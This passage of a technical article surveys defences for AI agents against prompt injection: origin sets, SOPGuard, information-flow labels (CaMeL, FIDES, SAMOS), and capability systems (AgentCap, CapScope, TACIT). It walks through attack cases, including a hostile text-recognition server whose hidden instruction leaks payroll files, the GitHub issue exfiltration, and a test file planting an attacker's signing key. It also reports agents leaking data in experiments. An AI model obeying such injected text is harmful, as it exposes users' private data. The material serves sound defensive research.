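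Google's answer is *Agent Origin Sets*. For each task, a gating function selects the relevant origins and marks each as *read-only* or *read-writable*. The agent may read both kinds, but it may click and type only on read-writable ones. The browser can keep content from all other origins away from the model, so the model would not see an advertisement embedded in the recipe page. Data the agent has read can go only to the read-writable origins. The gating function doesn't see web content, so a hostile page can't address it directly.

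Other checks surround this one:

- A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. It sees a description of the action but not the page.
- Ordinary code restricts the web addresses that the model generates to known public ones, since a made-up address could carry stolen data.
- The user must confirm visits to certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and any login with a saved password. The agent also tries to pause before purchases and messages.

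Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set, so either the agent could read pages outside that set, or it could type into every origin it needed to read. In August 2026, Berschadski wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits agents to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task". He doesn't mention a separate read-only set, so Google may not have added it yet.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven browsers with agents in January and February 2026. They carried out a complete theft of data across origins on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions for the same attack, which could work if a prompt injection succeeded. The same-origin policy in those browsers therefore depended on the agent's resistance to injection. Brave, Edge and Firefox were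 safer because their agents could do less.

### Two servers in one context

The invoice example shows why hosts can't simply adopt the browser's rule. If the recognition server and the mail server count as two origins, a strict same-origin policy would block text from passing from the first to the second. But the worker wants the agent to email the invoice total, which is part of that text. People connect several servers to combine their data, so nearly every useful request would need an exception.

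CORS doesn't transfer well either. On the web, the site that holds the data decides which other sites may read it, and a bank has good reason to be careful. With agents, the recognition company would decide where text from the worker's invoice may go, although the rule exists to contain that company. The worker, her employer or the host would have to write the exceptions instead.

Reading another site's text is also more dangerous for a model than for a script, because the model may follow instructions in the text instead of treating it as data. A closer parallel to a model reading untrusted text is a web page that loads another company's script, which runs with all the rights of the page. The same-origin policy allows this, and the page's owner accepts the risk. A host takes a similar risk whenever it adds a stranger's text to a context that also contains private data.

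Wang and colleagues measured the consequences in browsers that still enforced the ordinary same-origin policy. An agent first completed a task on a page with private data, such as a mailbox or a bank account. It then visited a second page where an attacker had hidden instructions. The open-source browser BrowserOS, using GPT-5.4, copied private data from a staff-records page to a Reddit page in 3% of runs. For most kinds of private page, it copied the data into a Google Form every time.

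Without an attacker, the agent leaked nothing when it visited the two pages one after the other. When one page embedded the other and the user asked for a written summary, the agent copied the embedded data in every run.

Wang and colleagues then built SOPGuard, which gives the agent a rule similar to the browser's. The tool labels everything the agent reads with its origin. Before the agent writes text to a page, SOPGuard asks the user for approval if any of the text's labels differ from that page's origin.

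The hard part is working out where a piece of text came from. SOPGuard asks the model which earlier data it used, because attaching every origin the agent had visited would constantly raise false alarms. GPT-5.4's answers scored at least 0.955 out of 1 for agreement with human labels. But the check depends on a model that has read hostile text. Attacks designed to corrupt the model's answers raised the leak rate slightly, and Wang and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may be possible.

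In the main tests, SOPGuard cut violations to zero. Wang and colleagues don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so the result doesn't show that SOPGuard protects a user who approves everything. A version for MCP would interrupt the worker with an approval prompt even when the recognition server was honest, because the total comes from one server and goes to another. If the model had added salaries to the email, the prompt could list the payroll files as a second source, but she would have to notice the addition.

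None of this would stop a recognition company from keeping a copy of the invoice, just as browsers have never stopped websites from keeping what their users upload.

### Late protection and a few powerful vendors

Browsers got much of this protection long after the web had spread. Barth and colleagues trace the single-program design to NCSA Mosaic in 1993. Barth, Jackson and Reis announced the Chromium design on the project's blog in 2008, and Chrome did not turn on Site Isolation for most desktop users until 2018.

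By then, websites depended on how browsers worked, so Barth and colleagues required their restrictions to be invisible to websites. They criticise research browsers that isolated sites more strictly but were less compatible with existing websites. They ran 10,115 compatibility tests and visited the 500 most popular websites by hand to fix whatever had broken.

Agent hosts could put a local server in its own process in much the same way, although servers that expect broad access would need permissions. Separate contexts are harder to add later, because users already expect the model to remember one server's answer when it calls the next. They would immediately notice the drawbacks of separation, including tasks that no longer work.

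Browser makers could also make websites accept their rules, because a few companies controlled how nearly everyone reached the web. They later used this power to push websites towards HTTPS. But anyone can build an MCP host from a free development kit, and a strict host may lose users to a more permissive one. Even the browser makers, who all enforce the same-origin policy against scripts, haven't agreed on a rule for agents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found wide differences among the seven products they tested.

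## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

SOPGuard needs the office worker's approval whenever text crosses from one origin to another, because its labels record only where the text came from. *Information-flow control* can also label data with who may read it. A host could then email the invoice total to the accountant without prompting the worker, and still block an email containing the salaries. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the approach to work by Denning in 1976. When researchers apply it to agents, ordinary code checks each tool call against the labels, so the outcome doesn't depend on whether the model detects an attack.

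### Labels and how they combine

Labels usually cover two properties. *Confidentiality* is how secret the data is, and *integrity* is how trustworthy its source is. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest scheme, which labels data as either public or secret and either trusted or untrusted.

The label "public" ranks below "secret", and "trusted" ranks below "untrusted". Data may move only to a place with an equal or higher label. For example, a public price list may go into a secret file, but a secret file may not go on a public website. Similarly, untrusted text may not be used in a decision reserved for trusted text.

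Anything the agent makes from several sources gets the *join* of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. A summary of a public web page and a secret memo is therefore secret, and a single untrusted source makes the whole summary untrusted.

Offices need finer distinctions than public and secret, so Costa and colleagues also use lists of permitted readers. A shorter list is more restrictive, and the join keeps only the people who appear on every list. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures yet, has also written. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, because {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The agent therefore can't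 reply to Marco on its own, though it could if Priya had copied him on her email.

For data made from x and y, the rule for combining labels and the rule for sending are:

readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Allow a message only if recipients ⊆ readers(content)

The strict goal behind such rules is *noninterference*, which holds if changing the secret inputs changes nothing an outsider can observe. Suppose the agent ran the invoice task twice, with different salaries in the payroll files. Under noninterference, the recognition company and the accountant would receive exactly the same messages in both runs. For integrity, noninterference means that changing untrusted text never changes which consequential actions the agent takes, such as deleting a file.

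### The invoice, call by call

Suppose the worker's employer has written labels for the invoice and the payroll files. The mail system belongs to the employer, so only an email's recipients count as its readers. The recognition server is hostile and adds an instruction to the text it returns.

| Step | Data | Permitted readers | Integrity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The worker's request | Anyone | Trusted | The agent starts work |
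| 2 | Invoice image, sent to the recognition server | Worker, accountant, recognition company | Untrusted | Allowed, since the company is a permitted reader |
| 3 | Text returned by the server | Worker, accountant, recognition company | Untrusted | The host attaches these labels |
| 4 | Total, emailed to the accountant | Worker, accountant, recognition company | Untrusted | Allowed, since the accountant is a permitted reader |
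| 5 | Payroll file, opened because of the hidden instruction | Worker, payroll manager | Trusted | Allowed, since the agent works for the worker |
| 6 | Total and salaries, emailed to the accountant | Worker | Untrusted | Blocked |

The host would also block the salaries if the model put them in its next call to the recognition server. Unlike Pipelock's limits on the amount of data sent, the label works even on a single salary sheet.

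The rule on readers doesn't stop the hidden instruction from causing harm that sends nothing to anyone, such as making the agent delete the worker's mail. Costa and colleagues therefore add a rule that a consequential call must come from a trusted context. If that rule applied to every call, it would also block the legitimate email in step 4, because the model has read untrusted invoice text by then.

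*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise between the two rules. A call to a tool that sends data out must either come from a trusted context or send only data that the recipient may read. Calls to other consequential tools must come from a trusted context. The honest email passes because the accountant may read the total. The email with the salaries fails both rules, and an instruction to delete mail fails the trusted-context rule.

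### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 *Dual LLM pattern*, in which one model plans and can use tools, while a *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools.

For the invoice, the planning model reads the worker's request and writes a short program, roughly like this:

```
text  = read_text(invoice)
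total = ask_quarantined("What is the total?", text)
send_mail(accountant, total)
```

A custom Python interpreter then runs the program:

1. It sends the invoice to the recognition server and stores the reply in `text`. It attaches a record of the data's sources and permitted readers to the value.
2. It passes `text` to the quarantined model, which returns the total. The total inherits the restrictions on `text`.
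3. Before it sends the email, it checks the recipient and the total against the rules for the mail tool. If the check fails, the email doesn't go out.

CaMeL's name for the information attached to each value is "capabilities". These are labels that the interpreter reads, not unforgeable references that grant access.

An instruction hidden in the invoice text can't add a step that opens the payroll files, because the planning model wrote the program before the text arrived. It can still cause the quarantined model to return a wrong total, which the accountant would then receive. Requiring the email body to contain only trusted data would prevent this, but it would also prevent the agent from sending any total read from an invoice.

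The fixed plan also limits which tasks CaMeL can do. Kolluri and colleagues note that the plan can't depend on what tools return. If the worker asked the agent to do whatever tasks were on her to-do list, the planning model would have to write the program without knowing what the tasks were.

### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model keep choosing actions as results arrive. The host labels the planner's whole context, which starts as trusted and public. It tries to keep the context that way by hiding from the planner any results that would make it less trusted or less public.

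When the recognition server replies, FIDES compares the label on each part of the result with the context's label. If a part is more restricted than the context, the host stores it in a *variable* and shows the planner only the variable's name, such as `#read_text_0`. The planner sees the other parts directly. It can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, and the host inserts the contents just before the call and checks their labels.

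If the planner needs something from the hidden text, it has two options:

- It can put a question to a quarantined model and specify the form of the answer. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label also records its type.
- It can inspect a variable, which puts the contents into its own context. The context then takes on the variable's label, and later calls face tighter checks.

The data type matters because a yes-or-no answer leaves little room for an attack. Suppose the worker asks the agent to email the accountant only if the invoice is overdue. The quarantined model reads the text and answers true or false, and the planner uses that answer to decide whether to send the email. The answer is untrusted, but a policy can accept it because the hostile server controls only one bit of what the planner reads. Free text could contain a complete instruction, so the policy would be stricter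 about it.

Costa and colleagues' formal rules still let some attacks change the content of a message. For instance, a poisoned email can make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which the planner would send on without reading. To prevent this, the operator would have to require that the message's contents be trusted, as well as the decision to send it. FIDES stopped every injection that violated its policies in the main benchmark, but completed fewer tasks than an agent without defences.

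### SAMOS

CaMeL and FIDES require a new kind of agent. SAMOS, described in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), leaves the agent unchanged and puts the checks in a gateway. It labels tools instead of individual pieces of data, which makes it easier to add to existing MCP software but less precise.

Each tool gets two labels, `read_confidentiality` for the sources it reads and `write_confidentiality` for the places it writes to. The tool's developer or the person who deploys it sets each label to high or low. Optional annotations list the network addresses, files, environment variables, programs and software libraries the tool needs, and the operator can turn these into sandbox settings.

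The user's host connects to the gateway instead of the servers. The gateway presents all the servers' tools as one list and tracks the session's confidentiality level, which changes as the agent calls tools. It checks each new call against that level and blocks calls that break the policy.

Ntousakis demonstrates this on a known attack against GitHub's MCP server. A user asks an agent to deal with the issues in a public repository. One issue, written by an attacker, contains instructions to collect information from the user's other repositories and add it to a public file. Under SAMOS, reading the public issues gives the session a low level. When the agent then tries to open a private repository, which has a high level, the gateway blocks the request.

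The gateway refuses the read, before any private data reaches the model. A rule on readers would normally allow the read and block the later write to the public file. Refusing the read is safer if the model may leak data in ways the gateway doesn't detect, but it also blocks legitimate tasks that need both public and private sources. For such tasks, Ntousakis suggests using a separate session and a different agent for the public material.

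Giving a tool one label causes trouble when it handles different kinds of data. GitHub's file-reading tool can open public and private repositories, so Ntousakis proposes either changing the tool to return a label with each result or splitting it into two tools. The worker's mail tool has a similar problem because a single high or low label can't distinguish mail to the accountant from mail to a stranger.

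A simpler version of the idea needs no gateway. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes Tim Kellogg's proposal to mark tools red if they expose the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if they take critical actions. The agent then avoids using both colours at once. Kellogg had about 200 tools, so he used a language model to classify them.

SAMOS assumes that tools behave correctly and don't deliberately leak information. It can catch a model that an attacker has misled through an honest GitHub server, but a hostile recognition server breaks the assumption. SAMOS also ties its tracking to MCP sessions, which the July 2026 revision removed, so a gateway built today would need another way to tell which calls belong to the same task.

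### Trust and sensitivity labels in MCP

Developers could label data more consistently if the protocol had fields for labels. SEP-1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", would add them. SEP stands for Specification Enhancement Proposal, the project's formal route for changes to MCP. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote SEP-1913 after their companies ran into gaps while using MCP in production.

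MCP's current hints describe a tool, while SEP-1913 also describes the data that passes through it. gyorgy, in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, lists four fields:

- `sensitiveHint`, with the levels low, medium and high
- `privateHint`, for private data
- `maliciousActivityHint`, for signs of an attack
- `attribution`, for where the data came from

A server could attach these labels to a result, and a host could then enforce a rule such as "do not send private data to open-world tools". A March 2026 post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes how the labels would build up over a session. Sensitivity can rise but never fall, a true-or-false hint stays true once any result sets it to true, and the list of sources grows as data passes between contexts. Ntousakis writes that each call updates the session's level in SAMOS, but he doesn't state whether a low result can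 reduce a high level. If it could, an agent might read the payroll files, open a public page and then be allowed to publish the salaries.

Because sensitivity never falls, the payroll data already in the session keeps its high label even if a dishonest recognition server marks its reply as low. But the server can still leave out the warning that its own text may be hostile. In gyorgy's view, the new fields let honest servers give more information but do nothing to expose dishonest ones. A cautious host would treat every unmarked result from an unfamiliar server as untrusted, which it can do without SEP-1913.

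The proposal was still a draft in April 2026, when Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up an interest group to examine it alongside other annotation proposals. The group can only recommend changes, and one of its listed open questions was whether tool results should carry annotations at all. SEP-1913 does not appear in the protocol's later index of accepted and final proposals, which runs into October. A post by Nuri (2025), updated that month, confirms that the latest specification still has the original annotations with the same defaults.

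Some software already sends labels that are not yet in the specification. MCP messages have a general metadata field, `_meta`, and the maintainers recommend testing new annotations there first. Microsoft and GitHub worked together to put labels in this field. GitHub's server can now mark content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. Marking private content as trusted assumes that nobody hostile can write to a private repository. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, has an experimental setting that tracks the labels and checks them before calls, but only for selected GitHub tools.

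Microsoft published a gateway that adds labels for servers that don't supply them. For each tool, the operator chooses a policy and writes a short function that works out the result's label from the arguments' labels. This works better against hostile servers than SEP-1913 does, because the label comes from the operator. But the operator has to do this for every tool, and Microsoft has covered only selected tools from its own servers. It plans to develop a proposal with the MCP community to add labels and policies to the protocol.

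### Labels that only accumulate

As an agent reads more data during a long session, the join can only become more restrictive. *Label creep* is the resulting build-up of sensitive labels on data that may no longer contain anything sensitive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that every piece of data can eventually carry every label, which defeats the purpose of labeling. If the worker's agent read a salary figure in the morning, the host might refuse to let it email an unrelated invoice total in the afternoon.

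This is less of a problem in ordinary programs because analysts can trace which variables affect which outputs. A language model reads its whole context at once, so the safe assumption is that everything in it influenced the answer. Researchers have proposed several ways to relax this assumption.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that assigning sensitive tool calls to particular agents can reduce the loss of useful work. For example, one agent could handle payroll and another invoices, so the salary labels would never reach the invoice task. FIDES gets a similar benefit within one agent by hiding results in variables.

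Another approach is to estimate which inputs affected an output. *Sightline* (2026) keeps only the labels of inputs that it judges to have flowed into a tool call. On an agent that used the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the label creep and missed flows in 3.9% of episodes. Under a rule like the one in FIDES, which blocks consequential calls with untrusted labels, it let through none of the 34 attack calls. However, a missed flow drops a label that should have been kept, so the host loses the guarantee that made labels attractive compared with a filter. Costa and colleagues describe a stricter version by Siddiqui and colleagues, which finds the messages that influenced a response and then regenerates the response from those messages alone.

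*APPA* (2026) gives each tool a contract stating the label its result is expected to add and the conditions for calling the tool. The host can therefore check a call against the label the session would have afterwards. In the invoice task, the host could recognise that opening the payroll files would prevent the planned email from being sent, and avoid opening them.

### Approved exceptions

Strict flow rules would block many tasks that users want. A company has to send out some confidential data, and an agent may need to follow instructions in a document that someone else wrote. *Declassification* permits a particular release of secret data, and *endorsement* lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a stated purpose.

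An attacker could try to trigger these exceptions, so *robust declassification* allows a release only when the decision came from a trusted context. If the worker explicitly asks the agent to email a salary sheet to her manager, and the agent has read no untrusted text, the host can treat the email as her own choice. Microsoft's policy for its Teams messaging tool works this way. It allows a message from a trusted context, and otherwise checks whether all members of the channel may read the content. If some may not, it names them and asks the user.

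Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent that can ask the user to endorse data. In their example, an email contains a to-do list with ten tasks, each needing a consequential call. If the planner reads the email without an endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. Endorsing the email first replaces these with a single approval. Kolluri and colleagues left out a matching option for declassification, because whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation.

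Fewer prompts may help people pay attention, but a wrong answer has larger effects. If the worker endorses invoice text that contains a hidden instruction, the planner treats the instruction as trusted and can make consequential calls based on it. Ten prompts would protect an inattentive user better than one endorsement only if she would have rejected one of the ten.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes a checker that decides whether data can be released to unknown recipients. Code intercepts each call that writes or shares data, so a deceived model can't skip the check. The checker receives the outgoing text and every sensitive record that the tracker identifies as a possible source, so it can look for paraphrased or coded versions of those records. A filter that reads only the message would probably miss them. The user no longer makes the decision, but the host then depends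 on the checker's judgement.

### Information revealed by the choice of action

An agent can reveal a secret without sending it. Suppose an injected instruction tells the agent to call the recognition server twice if a colleague earns more than a certain amount, and once otherwise. The calls don't contain the salary, but the company can count them to learn whether the colleague earns more than that amount. Researchers call this an *implicit flow*, and noninterference forbids it.

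Costa and colleagues chose a weaker property, *explicit secrecy*. It restricts data that passes directly into a message or a file, but not what an observer can infer from the order or number of calls. They argue that noninterference would be too restrictive for agents, because once an agent had called any tool that might read secret data, it could no longer call any tool that might write somewhere public. After opening a payroll file, the worker's agent could not use the recognition server for the rest of the session.

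They also point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system for tracking private data on Android phones, accept the same trade-off. It is reasonable when an attacker gets one chance to learn one bit, but less so when an agent calls a hostile server hundreds of times, because the bits add up. Their guarantees also don't cover what an attacker can learn from timing or the size of network messages, and *APPA* doesn't cover timing either.

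Hiding data from the planner reduces these leaks, because a planner that never sees the salary can't base a choice on it. CaMeL's fixed plan has a similar effect, though the contents and length of a message can still vary with the data.

### Relying on what the server returns

According to Aun and colleagues, CaMeL and FIDES label a server's reply based mainly on the tool's identity and the inputs to the current call. The label is correct only if the reply depends on that call alone, a condition Aun and colleagues call *invocation purity*.

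A text-recognition server could keep a salary sheet from one call and hide the salaries in the invoice text it returns in a later call. The host would give that reply the same label as the invoice, so an email containing the salaries could pass every check and go out to the accountant. Aun and colleagues built a server that broke the assumption that a reply contains only data from its own call, and CaMeL labelled the server's reply public.

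A host could label every reply with the restrictions on everything the server has ever received, but labels would then accumulate even faster. The fresh copies that Aun and colleagues propose avoid this, but only for local servers.

Tool definitions raise the same problem before any call. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trusted, and Kolluri and colleagues assume the same of the tools' code. An instruction hidden in a description would therefore count as trusted. If the host marked the description as untrusted, the planner's context would be untrusted from the start, and the host would block consequential actions that didn't qualify under the rule on readers. An operator can avoid this by writing the descriptions for unfamiliar servers itself, though this takes more work for each tool.

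Labels also govern only the calls that pass through the host, so a local server still needs a sandbox.

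## Capabilities in place of consent prompts

Information-flow control lets an agent open the payroll files and then restricts where the salaries may go. Capability systems act earlier and withhold the payroll files unless the task needs them. The agent can use a resource only if it holds a capability for it, which is an unforgeable reference that names the resource and carries the right to use it. Supporters also hope to remove most consent prompts. If the office worker has given her agent only one invoice and a way to write to one person, the host has little left to ask her about.

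### Permission lists and capabilities

Most computer systems control access with a list of who may do what. When a program asks for a file by name, the system checks the list and opens the file if the program's user is allowed to open it. The program never specifies which of her rights it means to use. Rights that a program holds at all times and can use in this way are called *ambient authority*. The worker's agent has ambient authority over her mail because her login token permits sending, and the mail server accepts messages to strangers as well as to the accountant.

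With a capability, the program presents the reference itself, and the system doesn't need to look up anyone's identity. A file descriptor is a rough equivalent. *Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes it as a handle to a specific open file. A program that receives a descriptor from another program can use that one file without the right to open any others.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

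Hardy rejects several repairs. The compiler can't refuse every file in that directory, because some users may have good reason to write there. Protecting only the billing file leaves other sensitive files exposed. The system's rules for opening a file already had fourteen "and"s and "or"s when he last wrote them down. The company added a way for the compiler to declare whether it was using its own authority or the user's, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities.

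Under a capability system, the compiler would hold a reference to the statistics file, and the user would supply a reference to the debugging file. The user couldn't supply one for the billing file because he wouldn't have one. An agent with a mail tool and payroll access is in much the same position as the compiler. It acts partly on the worker's request and partly on text from strangers, and uses the same standing rights for both.

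### Narrowing, delegation and revocation

Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog, traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn on computers that serve many users at once. In their design, each computation could use only the capabilities on its list. It could start a subordinate computation and give it some of these capabilities. According to the historical account *Early Capability Architectures*, the `GRANT` instruction copied a capability to the subordinate's list with chosen access rights, and `UNGRANT` deleted it. A computation could share the right to read a file without sharing the right to change it, but it couldn't share a right that it lacked. Passing on a right is called *delegation*, and passing on fewer rights than one holds is called *narrowing*.

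The *object-capability model* applies the same rule inside a program. Code can act on an object, such as a file or a network connection, only if it holds a reference to that object. It can start with the reference, create the object itself, or receive the reference from other code that already has it, but it can't look up a file by name. A reviewer can therefore work out the most a component could do from the references it can obtain, even if its author was hostile.

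Critics objected that whoever holds a reference can use it, so nobody knows who is responsible for misuse. *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* addresses this with Horton, a protocol that places intermediary objects between the parties. If Alice's program passes Bob's program a reference to one of Carol's objects, Carol can attribute misbehaviour to Bob and suspend his access. The original programs don't have to change.

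A second criticism was that nobody could take a capability back. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this the "Irrevocability Myth". *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro) blames the supposed proofs on a narrow analysis, which examined only who held references to what and assumed that this arrangement was the sole means of control. A program between the holder and a resource, such as a file, can also control access. In the *Caretaker Pattern*, described on C2 Wiki, the owner hands out a reference to a forwarder, the caretaker, which passes requests on to the file. The owner keeps a separate switch, and turning it off disables every copy of that reference. The forwarder can also allow some operations and refuse others.

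A capability passed between machines is usually a signed token. These tokens are hard to revoke because a recipient that checks one offline doesn't learn that it has been revoked. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens that last about five minutes, after which the agent must renew them.

### The powerbox

A user needs some way to grant a capability, and a *powerbox* turns an action she would take anyway into the grant.

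In a conventional system, a word processor runs with all the user's rights. When she selects a letter in its file dialog, the program opens that letter, but it could also open any of her other files without asking. In a powerbox system, the word processor starts without access to her files and has the system display the file dialog. The dialog runs outside the program and lists her files, but the program can't see the list. When she picks the letter, the system gives the program a capability for that letter alone. The system doesn't show an "Allow access to this file?" prompt, because she already granted access by picking the letter.

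Browsers handle uploads in a similar way. A web page can't read a file from the user's computer until she picks it in the browser's own dialog.

The powerbox has an advantage over a prompt when the user is inattentive. She can dismiss a prompt without reading it, but she has to look for the letter to get her own work done, and choosing the wrong file spoils that work. A hostile program could still deceive her, for example by displaying "Select your payroll file to continue". The method also requires her to be present.

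### The invoice with one recipient

Suppose the worker drags the invoice into her chat client and picks the accountant from an address book that the host displays. Each action works like a powerbox. The host now holds a capability to read one image and another to send mail to one address. It keeps both outside the model's context and gives the model only short handles for them. The record for the mail capability might look like this:

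```
mail_1
  action:   send a message
  to:       the accountant's address
  uses:     1
  expires:  when the task ends
```

The mail tool shown to the model has no recipient field. It accepts the handle and the message text, and the host fills in the address before calling the mail server with the worker's login token.

By contrast, a host that relies on consent prompts gives the agent its usual broad access and asks "Allow send_mail?" before the agent sends mail. The question is about the tool, so a "yes" covers whatever recipient and content the model has chosen. In the table's scenario, the worker approves everything and the recognition server hides an instruction in the invoice text.

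| Hidden instruction | "Allow send_mail?" | `mail_1` and the invoice image |
|---|---|---|
| Email the payroll files to a stranger | Sent | Impossible, since the agent has neither the files nor a way to write to the stranger |
| Email the payroll files to the accountant | Sent | Impossible, since the agent doesn't have the files |
| Send the accountant a hundred messages | Sent | Only one goes out |
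| Give the accountant a false total | Sent | Sent |

A more informative consent prompt narrows the gap between prompts and capabilities. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that a confirmation describe the action's effect, including the recipients and the attachment, instead of just asking whether to continue. A careful worker who saw the full message could catch the false total, which the capability does not prevent. A host could use both, and the capability would still protect her when she didn't read the prompt.

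Neither approach restricts the recognition server's own code, so a local server still needs a sandbox.

Most people type a request instead of picking items from lists, so the host has to decide which capabilities the request implies. Agent designs do this in different ways.

### AgentCap: a token for each call

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, place a policy engine and a gateway between the agent and its MCP servers. A tool call goes through these steps:

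1. The model proposes a call and declares its purpose, which must be on a fixed list for that tool.
2. The policy engine checks the agent, the request and the session. If any check fails, it refuses.
3. Otherwise it signs a token for that agent, session, action and resource, with an expiry time and a limit on the number of calls.
4. The gateway verifies the token, checks that nobody has revoked it or used it up, and forwards the call.

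In the published banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must already hold a token for reading the account balance, and its declared purpose must be paying a bill or sending a payment. The declared purpose is a weak check because the model supplies it, and an injected instruction could supply the same one.

The stronger check concerns the recipient, which the policy marks as protected. The policy engine accepts a protected argument only if it is supported by trusted context, such as the user's request or a field the application controls. It refuses a recipient that appears only in a document the agent has read. For the invoice, the worker's request mentions "the accountant" but gives no address, so the policy's author would have to mark the worker's address book as trusted. The token's listed fields don't include the recipient, so the design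 apparently relies on its own wrapper to send the same arguments that the policy engine checked.

An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session. If *a* is the action, *r* the resource, *b* the number of calls, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations allowed, the child's token must satisfy:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The child gets the same right as its parent, but it can't keep that right longer or use it for more calls, and every chain of delegation eventually ends. The gateway checks each link back to the token that the policy engine signed. The token also names its holder, so unlike a simple key, it doesn't work for an agent that copies it.

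AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after each refusal or suspicious result. With the default settings, three such events lower the score from 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses write access after the second event and all access after the third. The banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so a single refusal would block new payments. By the published formula, an agent would need 79 normal results to recover. Text that tricked the agent into one forbidden request could therefore stop it from paying bills.

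### CapScope: different rights for each sub-agent

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) covers coding agents that divide a job among sub-agents. Its example is a request to fix failing tests in a login module. One sub-agent, the runner, runs the tests, and another, the patcher, edits the source code. An attacker has altered a test file so that its output includes an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed, with a new key to write into the source code. The new key belongs to the attacker, who could use it to forge logins.

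CapScope, built by Bouras and colleagues, gives only the patcher permission to edit source files. The runner reads the false notice and may try to follow it, but it has no write permission. A list of forbidden files wouldn't block the edit, because the target is an ordinary source file, and neither would a policy for the whole task, because it has to allow source edits for the repair.

CapScope assigns these rights before any agent opens the project. A separate model call receives only the user's request and the file and folder names, and predicts what the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and sets it as the fixed limit on rights for the whole task. An agent that creates a sub-agent proposes rights for it, and the host drops any that exceed the limit. Hidden text can influence what an agent proposes but can't raise the limit.

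The host stores each right as a kind of action and a scope, such as writing within `src/` or running commands that begin with `pytest`. It splits compound commands and checks each part, so permission to run `pytest` doesn't cover a second command added after it. Rashidi reports a test in which 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands found on GitHub could be bypassed, depending on the method.

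Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope is not an object-capability system. The model still names files and commands as text, and the host looks them up in a table, much as Hardy's operating system did. The protection comes from giving each agent its own short table. An agent that holds two rights for two purposes could still confuse them.

Some permitted commands also do more than their scope suggests. Running `pytest` executes code from the project, and search commands such as `grep` may read files outside an agent's read scope. CapScope therefore needs a sandbox as well.

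### TACIT: rights that a compiler tracks

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes having the agent write a short Scala program instead of calling tools one at a time. The system, TACIT, runs as an MCP server, so existing hosts can connect to it. The compiler checks every program before it runs and rejects any that could use a capability in a way the types don't allow.

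To read files, the program asks for a folder and receives a capability, here called `fs`, that exists only inside the block that follows:

```
requestFileSystem("/invoices"): fs =>
  fs.access("june.txt").read()
```

A program might try to keep access by returning a function that reads another file later. The function's type would record that it uses `fs`, which has no meaning outside the block, so the compiler would reject the program. AgentCap's tokens expire after a set time, whereas access in TACIT ends with the block of code. TACIT also bans language features, such as unchecked type conversions, that would let a program hide a capability from the compiler.

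TACIT protects secret data with the same method. Files in designated folders arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`. A program can transform the contents only with functions that hold no capabilities and so can't write a file or contact the network. When the program prints a wrapped value, the model receives `Classified(****)` and the user sees the real text on a separate channel. A trusted local model can read the contents, but its answer stays wrapped too. The worker could ask for the average salary and read the result without the cloud model receiving the payroll.

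A program could still leak a little information by taking longer when a salary is high, a risk that Odersky and colleagues leave outside their guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover outside commands that the program starts, where protection depends on the list of allowed commands. The compiler, the library and the local model all have to be trustworthy. Writing the library takes experience with an experimental part of Scala, but Odersky and colleagues put the reusable part at about 1,000 lines, which many agents could share.

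### PORTICO: rights that end with a subtask

An agent often needs a file for one step but keeps access for the rest of the job. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes PORTICO, which withdraws access when the step ends.

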